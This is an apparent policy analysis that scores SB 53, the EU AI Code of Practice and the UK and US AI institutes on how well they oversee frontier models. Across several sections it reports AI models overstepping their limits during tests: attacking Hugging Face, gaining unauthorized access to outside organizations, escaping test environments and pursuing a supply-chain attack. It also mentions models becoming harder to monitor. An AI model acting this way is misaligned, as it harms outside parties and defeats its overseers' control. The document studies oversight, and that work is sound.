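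"Trust but verify" overstates how much the enacted law lets the state verify. The state can review incident reports, read confidential summaries and go to court, but SB 53 gives it no power to test a model or send in an auditor. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies of a company's records. A company that redacts its framework under SB 53 must keep the original for five years, but the law does not give the state a routine right to see it. Removing the audits from the bill also removed most of the verification that Newsom's experts had recommended.

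It is also too early to judge the law by its results. The state doesn't have to issue its first annual summary of incidents until January 2027, and that summary will be anonymous and aggregated. Until then, the public can't tell how many incidents companies have reported, if any.

California has started to build the auditing system that SB 53 lacks. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two newer laws. SB 813 creates a class of state-credentialed auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, starting in 2029. Neither requires a company to have an audit. Under SB 813, a completed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability in a later lawsuit. Edelman's research on employers is a reason to watch how much weight judges give these audits.

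OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it by requiring developers to tighten security and to monitor for serious incidents while training and testing models. One technology executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller competitors might struggle to afford such measures, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own new safeguards were expensive and delayed its research. The proposal could still be right, because the Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was testing before public release.

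Newsom has changed his position the most. On 18 November, his office recommended baseline standards set by the state, compulsory independent testing at every stage of development, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The bill he vetoed two years earlier included both independent checks and a shutdown capability. He asked then for rules based on evidence, and some of that evidence now exists. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted the original draft.

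### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in 2025 banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It gave companies 72 hours to report an incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. New York dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and assigned oversight to a new office in its financial regulator. The shorter deadline helps with an incident like the one on the German forum only if the law's definition covers it.

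Illinois followed in 2026, and according to the Carnegie study, SB 53 inspired both states' laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to all three states' laws. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

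That is a sensible reason not to write today's tests into a statute. It doesn't explain why a company should be the only one to check its own compliance, or why an incident should count only after someone is hurt. Outside compliance checks and reports of incidents that haven't yet hurt anyone would remain useful as the technology changed. If more states copy the enacted California text, they will also copy its omissions, and legislators who never saw the earlier drafts may not notice them.

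### Scoring SB 53

The marks are based on the assumption that the law is meant to let the public and the state learn about a dangerous model in time to act. The first two columns compare the enacted law with two different starting points. The last column compares Newsom's recommendations, which are not yet law, with the enacted text.

| Feature | Law compared with voluntary frameworks | Law compared with the bill before the cuts | Recommendations compared with the law |
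|---|---|---|---|
| What is examined | strengthened: large developers must also address internal use | weakened: some incidents count only if they cause harm | strengthened: testing at every stage |
| Who examines it | kept: the company, with outsiders if it chooses | lost: no compulsory audit | strengthened: independent testers |
| What counts as good enough | kept: the company's own thresholds | kept: the same | strengthened: the state sets a baseline |
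| What follows from a bad result | strengthened: a penalty for breaking its own framework | weakened: a tenth of the maximum penalty | strengthened: the state can order a shutdown |
| What outsiders can see | strengthened: compulsory reports | weakened: less detail, and internal risk assessments stay confidential | strengthened: companies report more incidents to the state |

The first two columns show why Anthropic praised the law while Winshell called it weakened. Anthropic compared it with letting companies ignore their own frameworks, while Winshell compared it with the bill before legislators cut it down.

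The "strengthened" mark for consequences in the first column is the easiest to challenge. A company is fined for violating its framework, not for having a dangerous model, and a framework with few commitments is hard to violate. For a reader who expects companies to respond by promising less, "weakened" is the better mark. Comparing successive versions of the published frameworks would help to settle the question, and SB 53 makes that easier by requiring companies to publish every material change with a justification.

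## The EU Code of Practice: company practices rewritten as ways to meet a legal duty

California required companies to publish and follow safety frameworks they had already been writing for themselves. The European Union started with general legal duties in its AI Act, and independent experts then wrote a Code of Practice describing how companies could meet them.

Article 55 of the Act deals with general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The drafters of the Code reproduced its text in their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024. The developer of such a model must:

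- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

A company can't tell from this how much risk is acceptable or what it has to write down. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, addresses such questions in its Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025. The chapter has ten commitments, down from the 16 reported that March in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

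### From the Act to a model report

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs and follows the Code can show that it complies with the Act with less paperwork than other routes require. But the chapter's first objective says that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". That gives the EU AI Office grounds to check whether the company's paperwork reflects actual compliance, a check that many American judges failed to make with employers' procedures.

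The glossary comes closer to what Edelman described, because it defines "best practice" as whatever the developers of these models accept among themselves as the best way to handle the risks. But the Code usually calls for the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, so a company can't defend a weak test just by pointing out that its competitors run the same one.

To follow the chapter, a company writes a safety framework, identifies the risks of a particular model, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It then documents these steps in a Model Report, which it must give to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the EU market. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, as long as an interim version already gives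 the reasons for release.

The AI Office therefore reads the argument after the company has made its decision. During the drafting, companies worried that compulsory outside assessment would lead to "a de facto pre-approval regime". The final chapter gives no outsider the power of approval.

The drafters changed several other things between December 2024 and July 2025.

| Subject | Second draft | Final chapter |
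|---|---|---|
| Reasons for release | A "clear chain of reasoning" from evidence to safety claims | A "detailed justification" that the risks are acceptable |
| Open-ended testing | Suggested target for larger companies: 10% of research hours on exploratory safety work | Required, with no target |
| Limit on risk | The company sets it, where possible on a scale shared with other companies, and follows any AI Office guidance on it | The company sets and justifies it |
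| Safety margin | "Considerable" | "Appropriate" |
| Stopping | The company describes when it would not proceed | The company proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable |
| Outside evaluation before release | If the company can't show that the model adds no risk, or lacks the expertise | By default, with two exceptions |
| Public version of the report | The report with redactions | A summary, where necessary |

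### A safety case under another name

Measure 7.2 of the final chapter requires most of what a safety case contains. A company must justify in detail why a model's risks are acceptable, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed.

The final chapter doesn't use the term "safety case", and neither do the second draft's commitments on risk assessment and model reports. The drafters knew the term, since Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs, had co-written *Safety cases for frontier AI* with Buhl in 2024. They may have avoided it to stay close to existing risk management standards, which they called their primary goal for the second draft's commitments on assessing risk.

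The Code keeps much of the safety case method but calls the result a "justification", whereas adopters often take an impressive name without the method. This prevents a company from using the Code to benefit from the reputation of nuclear engineering. But someone who receives a "justification" has no engineering tradition to check it against, while for a "safety case" they could look up what engineers expect, such as independent checks and a log of hazards.

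The change from a "clear chain of reasoning" to a "detailed justification" matters for the same reason. The missing argument about novel attacks in the British template would have been a plain omission under the second draft's wording. Under the final wording, the AI Office would have to argue that a justification with a missing step isn't detailed enough.

An earlier cut may be more serious. The first draft required the report to match what the company used internally to make its decision. The drafters removed this requirement because some respondents objected that it was onerous and that legal departments might start demanding strict approval before staff could research risks at all. That was a good reason, but a company can now base its decision on one set of documents and write another for the regulator, which can lead to safety that exists only on paper.

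The Code is stronger on what happens after release. Suppose a company justifies a release by saying that its model can't find unknown flaws in software, and lists better testing tools as something that could change this. If an outside team then gets much better results from the model with new tools, the company has to update its report. Near misses, including those involving similar models, can also require an update. A company normally has to update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. These rules partly address Feakins and colleagues' complaint about AI safety cases that concentrate on release.

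### Two kinds of red teaming

Article 55 requires adversarial testing but doesn't call it red teaming. The Code lists red teaming as one example of an evaluation method, alongside question sets, benchmarks, simulations, and trials that measure how much a model helps people. A company could follow that part of the Code without doing anything it calls red teaming.

Two of the most useful parts of red teaming remain as requirements, though. Signatories must test models in an open-ended way to look for unexpected behaviour. If they rely on a safeguard to judge a risk acceptable, they must also find out how well it withstands attempts to break it. President Biden's executive order did roughly the reverse, keeping the term "red teaming" but only loosely specifying what it involved.

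The final chapter omits some details from the second draft. Under the second draft, companies were to test multilingual models in major European languages where this was relevant to the risk, and to include the perspectives of affected groups in open-ended red teaming. In the final chapter, tests must match the model's expected use, and engaging such groups is a general principle. Gaikwad's experiment with translated requests is a reason to think the language testing should have been kept.

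The Code's security appendix uses red teaming in its older sense, listing "frequent red-teaming" as a way to check who can get into a company's networks and buildings. The appendix also includes AI models among possible insider threats and lists sandboxes, or isolated test environments, as a protection against a model copying itself out. But the method it lists for checking protections against insiders, "periodic personnel integrity testing", suits employees better than models trying to escape a sandbox, and the intruder in the incidents of summer 2026 was a model.

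The general rules for evaluations are fairly demanding. Testers need enough time and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The drafters consider 20 business days adequate in most cases. Testers have to draw out at least as much of the model's ability as a relevant attacker could. The report must describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. An official interpreting 50 failed hacking tasks would find most of the necessary information in that report.

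The second draft went further by suggesting numerical targets. For the most serious risks, for example, engineers would have spent 75 percent as many hours on elicitation as on the company's largest non-safety project. The drafters dropped these targets. A company could have met some of them with busywork, but the targets would have made a half-hearted effort easier to spot.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

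The Code turns the capability thresholds from company frameworks into "systemic risk tiers". Each tier must be measurable and based at least partly on what a model can do. A company must define at least one tier that its model hasn't reached, and justify how its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin to account for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail.

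The company chooses both the limit and the margin, and the size of the margin can decide whether it may call a risk acceptable. Suppose a company considers a model acceptable if it succeeds at fewer than 10 percent of certain hacking tasks, and the model fails all 50 that it tries. As calculated earlier, its true success rate could still be about 5.8 percent. If the margin halves the limit to 5 percent, the company can't yet call the risk acceptable, because it would need 59 failures in a row. If the margin cuts the limit by a third, to about 6.7 percent, 50 failures are enough.

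The third draft already worked this way. The legal information service Lexis+ summarized it as asking developers to define their criteria for judging a risk acceptable. The second draft had aimed at a common scale and expected companies to follow any AI Office guidance on what level of risk was unacceptable. Without a common scale, two companies can reach opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models while each follows its own framework.

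Companies can arguably be left to decide first how much risk is acceptable, because nobody had an agreed measure of these risks in 2025 and a single limit fixed too early could have been badly wrong. The AI Office can also still issue guidance, which signatories have agreed to follow when interpreting the chapter. Until it does, the Office can reject a company's reasons, but no public body has decided how much risk Europeans should bear. British MPs found that no public body had decided this for their own country either.

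The Code's rule about stopping is much stronger than in the drafts or in most company policies. If-then commitments had been promises that companies could rewrite. Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must restrict, withhold or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

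The measure has no exception for what competitors do. The second draft encouraged companies to consider a model's benefits when explaining a release, but the final rules on acceptable risk don't mention benefits. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's current policy, which lets executives weigh benefits against risk. Anthropic could try to write such a comparison into its criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office would then have to decide whether a risk becomes acceptable because someone else is already imposing it.

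### Outside evaluators and "similarly safe" models

The Code makes independent outside evaluation the normal practice before release. The evaluator must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. Companies can release without this evaluation if they search early and find no qualified evaluator, but they must count its absence as extra uncertainty.

The AI Office is still working out how to judge evaluators. It plans to score them on their qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organizations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports positive feedback, concerns, and suggested changes to the criteria for financial independence. Financial independence will be difficult to judge, since an evaluator that earns most of its income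 from three AI companies may not want to upset any of them.

The Code also separates some roles inside the company. One way to meet its requirements is to give the job of monitoring risk management to an executive who isn't responsible for research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) traces such arrangements to other safety-critical industries and offers companies a checklist.

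The main exemption from outside evaluation is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. A new model qualifies only if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question, it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant simple benchmarks, apart from minor increases, and it has no known differences that would materially raise the risk. Under the second draft, models counted as similar if most AI safety researchers would expect them to have very similar risks. The final test is easier to apply but relies more on the company's own judgment.

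Exempting small updates is sensible because repeating a month of outside tests for each one would waste scarce evaluators' time. A genuinely more capable model shouldn't qualify. But the exemption has two weaknesses. First, a model that was on the market before the chapter was published can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's risk assessment, unless the company has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Second, small increases can add up. If each new model scored 2 percent higher than the last and then became the next reference, the tenth would score about 22 percent higher than the original. Each would need its own internal assessment and a report to the AI Office, but might not need an outside evaluation.

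For a similarly safe model, signatories are also exempt from two duties after release, but only for the risk in question. For other models, they must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

### What the public can see

The AI Office receives frameworks unredacted, and model reports with only the redactions that national security laws require. Everyone else gets a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies can remove sensitive commercial information from it. The second draft required them to weigh the harm of publishing such information against the benefit to society, and let them redact it if the harm was disproportionate.

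Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) criticized the third draft's weaker overall transparency requirements as a concern for smaller organizations. Hugging Face has a business interest in openness, but the criticism also applies to the final text. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks whether or not anyone considers publication necessary. A European researcher may therefore learn more about some companies from documents they publish under California law than from those they send to EU regulators.

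### How the first requests went

The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta isn't on the list, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. That chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how widely it is used. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. Outsiders can't easily check whether they do, because the full reports are confidential.

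The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. These apply to new models first and, from 2027, to models that were already on the market in 2025, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). On 24 August, the Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative. He is a lawyer for such companies, so he has seen it first-hand, but from their side.

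OpenAI and Anthropic soon faced more specific questions. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

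On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

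The Office's rejection of the first documents is a small but encouraging sign that it won't approve documents merely because companies submit them. It is less clear whether the Office can check what companies tell it. Three campaign and policy groups, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. Uuk reports that the groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

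### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Both sets of attacks came from models under test. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers argued in October that the exemption puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority.

The exemption is sensible because companies should look for dangerous abilities before a release, and they may look less hard if a bad test result can lead to a fine. The Code's drafters acted on a similar worry when they stopped requiring companies to report the exact documents behind their decisions.

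The Commission's side has arguments too. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this reading, since it expressly covers risks from a model's development. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, considers the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a Code that calls for managing risks before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the law, so their signatures don't settle the question.

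The lawyers seem to have the better argument about the tests themselves. Legislators probably meant "real-world" testing to cover planned trials, not tests in which the model ends up attacking other companies. The Commission has a stronger case if it asks how a company assessed and contained the risks of developing a model it meant to sell. That approach would still not cover a model the company never intended to release, however dangerous it was.

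### Scoring the Code

The marks are based on the assumption that the Code is meant to reveal an unacceptable risk, and stop the company from going ahead, before the model does serious harm.

| Feature | Final chapter compared with company frameworks | Final chapter compared with the second draft |
|---|---|---|
| What is examined | strengthened: four required risks, a search for others, and checks throughout a model's life | weakened: large-scale illegal discrimination is no longer a required risk, and the targets for testing are gone |
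| Who examines it | strengthened: independent evaluators by default | strengthened: a stricter definition of independence |
| What counts as good enough | strengthened: the company sets the limit but must justify it to the AI Office | weakened: no common scale |
| What follows from a bad result | strengthened: a duty not to proceed, linked to a law with fines | strengthened: a rule instead of a description of the company's own conditions |
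| What outsiders can see | strengthened: the AI Office gets nearly everything, the public much less | weakened: a summary replaces a redacted report |

Readers could lower the left-hand mark for "good enough" to "kept" if they think a limit means little when the company chooses it. The AI Office could justify the higher mark by rejecting a limit that a company had set too high. If the lawyers are right about the research exemption, the Office could enforce the checks in the top row only once a model is on the market, but both companies' models did their damage during tests.

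## Government institutes: what changed when "safety" left their names

A regulator that receives a company's test results needs people who can judge the quality of the tests. In Britain and the United States, many of these people work at government institutes founded in 2023 as AI safety institutes. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and the American one changed its name again in autumn 2026.

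### Britain's change in 2025

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

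AISI's stated mission shifted a little. In October 2024, it was to develop an empirical understanding of "frontier AI safety". Two years later, it was to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, including risks to national security and public safety. AISI's dated list of publications gives a better idea of what its staff worked on than these mission statements do.

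| Subject | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and hacking | Tests of abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology | Continued, with long simulated cyberattacks |
| Crime | No separate work listed | Fraud, cybercrime and child abuse images |
| Models acting against people's wishes | Tests of autonomy, and early work on safety cases | Many studies of alignment, sabotage, monitoring and escape from test environments |
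| Effects on people | Whether AI should seem human | Persuasion, voters' knowledge, flattery and productivity at work |
| Bias | In none of the titles | Outside the institute's focus |
| Companies | Tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models before release | The same, plus new agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft |

The institute also grew from about 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, to more than 100 technical staff by October 2026.

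Kyle was mostly right about the technical work. Crime was a real addition. Bias was an omission, though apparently more from the institute's remit than from its published research. (A title reveals little about everything a test covered, so there may have been more work on bias than the list suggests.)

Kyle (2025) told the chair of a Commons committee that other parts of his department would deal with bias. He named work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination. As he described them, neither involves testing frontier models before release. If a new model gave worse advice about welfare benefits to people with foreign names, it would no longer be AISI's job to look for the problem, though AISI might have the access needed to discover it.

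Kyle's letter also kept risks from "the models themselves" within the institute's scope. This was important because "security" usually suggests a human enemy, and a model might evade its developer's control without one. AISI went on to fund research on making AI systems behave as intended through its Alignment Project. By February 2026, the programme had funded 60 projects and raised £27 million with its partners.

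### The two American changes

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The renamed center was to become industry's main contact in government for research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems", as quoted in Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*.

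NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* confirms the institute's third name. The name probably changed within two weeks of President Trump's order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The institute still used its 2025 name in July 2026, but AISI and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) both used the new one on 12 October.

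The order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in documents other than statutes. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the official reason, that today's systems far exceed what people had in mind when the old term came into use. But the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which includes spam filters. In the industry, "superintelligence" usually means a system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field.

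Sahlin-Andersson's rules of formulation cover this kind of dramatized name. On NIST's page, the sentence about the institute's purpose is unchanged from 2025 except that "SI" replaces "AI". The meaning may still change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

"Superintelligence" has two very different meanings in American politics. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, a term that would include spam filters under the order's definition. Governor Newsom told California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Giella found federal web pages that use both terms.

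The change of 2025 had more substance than the change of 2026.

| | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | After the 2026 name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Guidelines and voluntary testing for safe, secure and transparent development | Testing for industry, comparing American and foreign AI, and opposing burdensome foreign rules | The same, with "SI" for "AI" |
| Published tests | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both with AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, Kimi K3 | Reportedly on hold |
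| Agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | Earlier agreements renegotiated; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added | Still voluntary |

The institute's evaluations now focus on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. That wording could exclude a danger that experts consider likely but nobody has yet shown. However, the institute has worked beyond those examples, since it helped write the 2026 guidance on AI agents that get around their operators' controls.

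In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the institute's focus areas as spreading AI use through the economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that officials had renegotiated the earlier agreements with companies to fit Lutnick's directives.

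The published tests also changed, from two American models in late 2024 to only Chinese models in the tests that NIST and AISI list from 2026. The institute may still test American models as thoroughly as before, but its readers learn little about them.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had started asking about the halt in August. The halt seems limited to test results, because NIST has issued guidance under the institute's newest name, including a draft on measuring "SI-driven uplift".

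The institute has also had trouble keeping a leader. One director lost the job within days in April 2026. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director took over temporarily. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politicians could soften or suppress findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and money.

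The name change did not cause this. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the institute about six months before October. Establishing the institute in law would make its position more secure. A House committee advanced a bill to do so in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

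### Two meanings of "AI security"

People use "AI security" to mean both protecting AI systems, such as by stopping a foreign spy from stealing a company's model, and protecting the country from what AI can do, such as by stopping a criminal from using a model to shut down a power station. These problems require different work. Locks, staff vetting and encrypted hardware could stop the spy, but they wouldn't make the model less useful to the criminal.

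*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for the whole field, based on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts, followed by a workshop. It covers both meanings, and one of its priorities is "harmonized terminology" so that people across the field can communicate. Participants didn't score that priority among the ten most important. The top priority is a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI.

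Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and evaluations and could profit from several of the paper's recommendations. Others work for RAND, which asked independent reviewers to look for signs of bias. Irregular's financial interest is a good reason to be careful with the calls for more testing and auditing, but it matters much less for the request for a shared vocabulary.

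AISI mainly uses "security" to mean protecting the country. NIST's mandate for the American institute uses it both in that sense and to mean protecting AI models from attack, and also includes searching for hidden "backdoors" in systems from rival countries. If both institutes announced that they had assessed the security of the same model, AISI might mean it had checked whether the model could help a hacker, while the American institute might mean it had checked whether a hacker could break into the model. In that case, an official would be wrong to treat the two assessments as confirming each other.

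Both meanings apply when an AI agent attacks systems during a test. This happened at AISI in 2026, when agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI later investigated why one of the agents, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that others rely on. To protect outsiders from the model, AISI had to secure its test environment, and it described the changes on 1 October.

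### Did the new names cost anything?

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of technology on society, expressed concern in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "disappointing" in UKTN (2025) because the focus had moved from bias and transparency to crime and national security. AI Now, a research institute, took AISI's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI, which also carry security risks.

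The critics were right about bias, and Kyle's answer that other programmes would handle it was incomplete. But AISI kept studying other social harms after the change, including whether chatbots misinform voters and how they persuade people, and published the persuasion research in *Science*. A stricter reading of "security" would have excluded much of this work.

The argument for the new names is that they protected the technical work from politicians who disliked the word "safety". Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's announcement resembled the new American administration's warnings against being too risk-averse about AI. In the United States, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, welcomed the 2025 change because the institute would still evaluate models and look for security vulnerabilities. AISI looks like a fairly successful example of what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

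This is plausible but impossible to confirm, since nobody knows what would have happened to either institute under its old name. Australia has an AI Safety Institute, but Australia's politics are different. The international network that all three belong to has also dropped the word. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

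Any protection the name gave AISI was limited. In September 2026, the White House asked leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI regained access after 17 days. AISI had no legal right to insist on access, a gap that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also identified.

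### From best practice to standards

On 12 October, AISI published a plan for turning its experience into guidance for companies. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. AISI wants to work with developers on the practices they need most urgently. These could "later inform formal technical standards", but AISI says it is not seeking to make them compulsory. Daws (2026) writes in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that the gaps are in how models are trained and evaluated.

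A voluntary approach is reasonable for a body without legal powers. AISI can revise its advice quickly, and after three years of testing it knows which practices fail. It has already spread one standard without a mandate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Companies have little reason to resist a free tool, but they may be less willing to adopt a practice that delays a training run by a month.

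AISI also needs companies' goodwill to get access to their models, so it has a reason not to ask them for too much. If a future law adopted the resulting standard, companies would have helped to define their own obligations, much as American employers did. Parliament could reduce this risk by giving AISI a right of access to models before turning any of the guidance into law. The American institute's mandate, by contrast, includes ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

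### Scoring the institutes

These institutes are meant to find out, independently of the companies, whether a frontier model is dangerous, and to tell people who can act on it. Each column compares an institute before and after "safety" left its name.

| Feature | AISI since 2025 | American institute after the 2025 change | American institute since the 2026 name |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is examined | strengthened: more on crime and loss of control, though bias is out | unclear: adds foreign models but stresses "demonstrable" risks | kept: the definition of AI is the same |
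| Who examines it | kept: government staff, if companies give access | kept: the same | weakened: staff reportedly answer to the White House |
| What counts as good enough | kept: no general pass mark | kept: the same | kept: the same |
| What follows from a bad result | kept: AISI advises, and companies decide | kept: the institute can't block a release | kept: the same |
| What outsiders can see | strengthened: more published findings, including on its own incident | weakened: published tests focus on Chinese models, then reportedly stop | unclear: new guidance, but no reported return of test results |

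Someone who considers discrimination as serious as hacking would criticize AISI's choice of what to examine. It is harder to dispute that the two countries differ in what outsiders can see. The names don't explain that difference, because both institutes dropped "safety" within four months of each other. Funding may explain part of it, since the American institute receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget according to the Associated Press.
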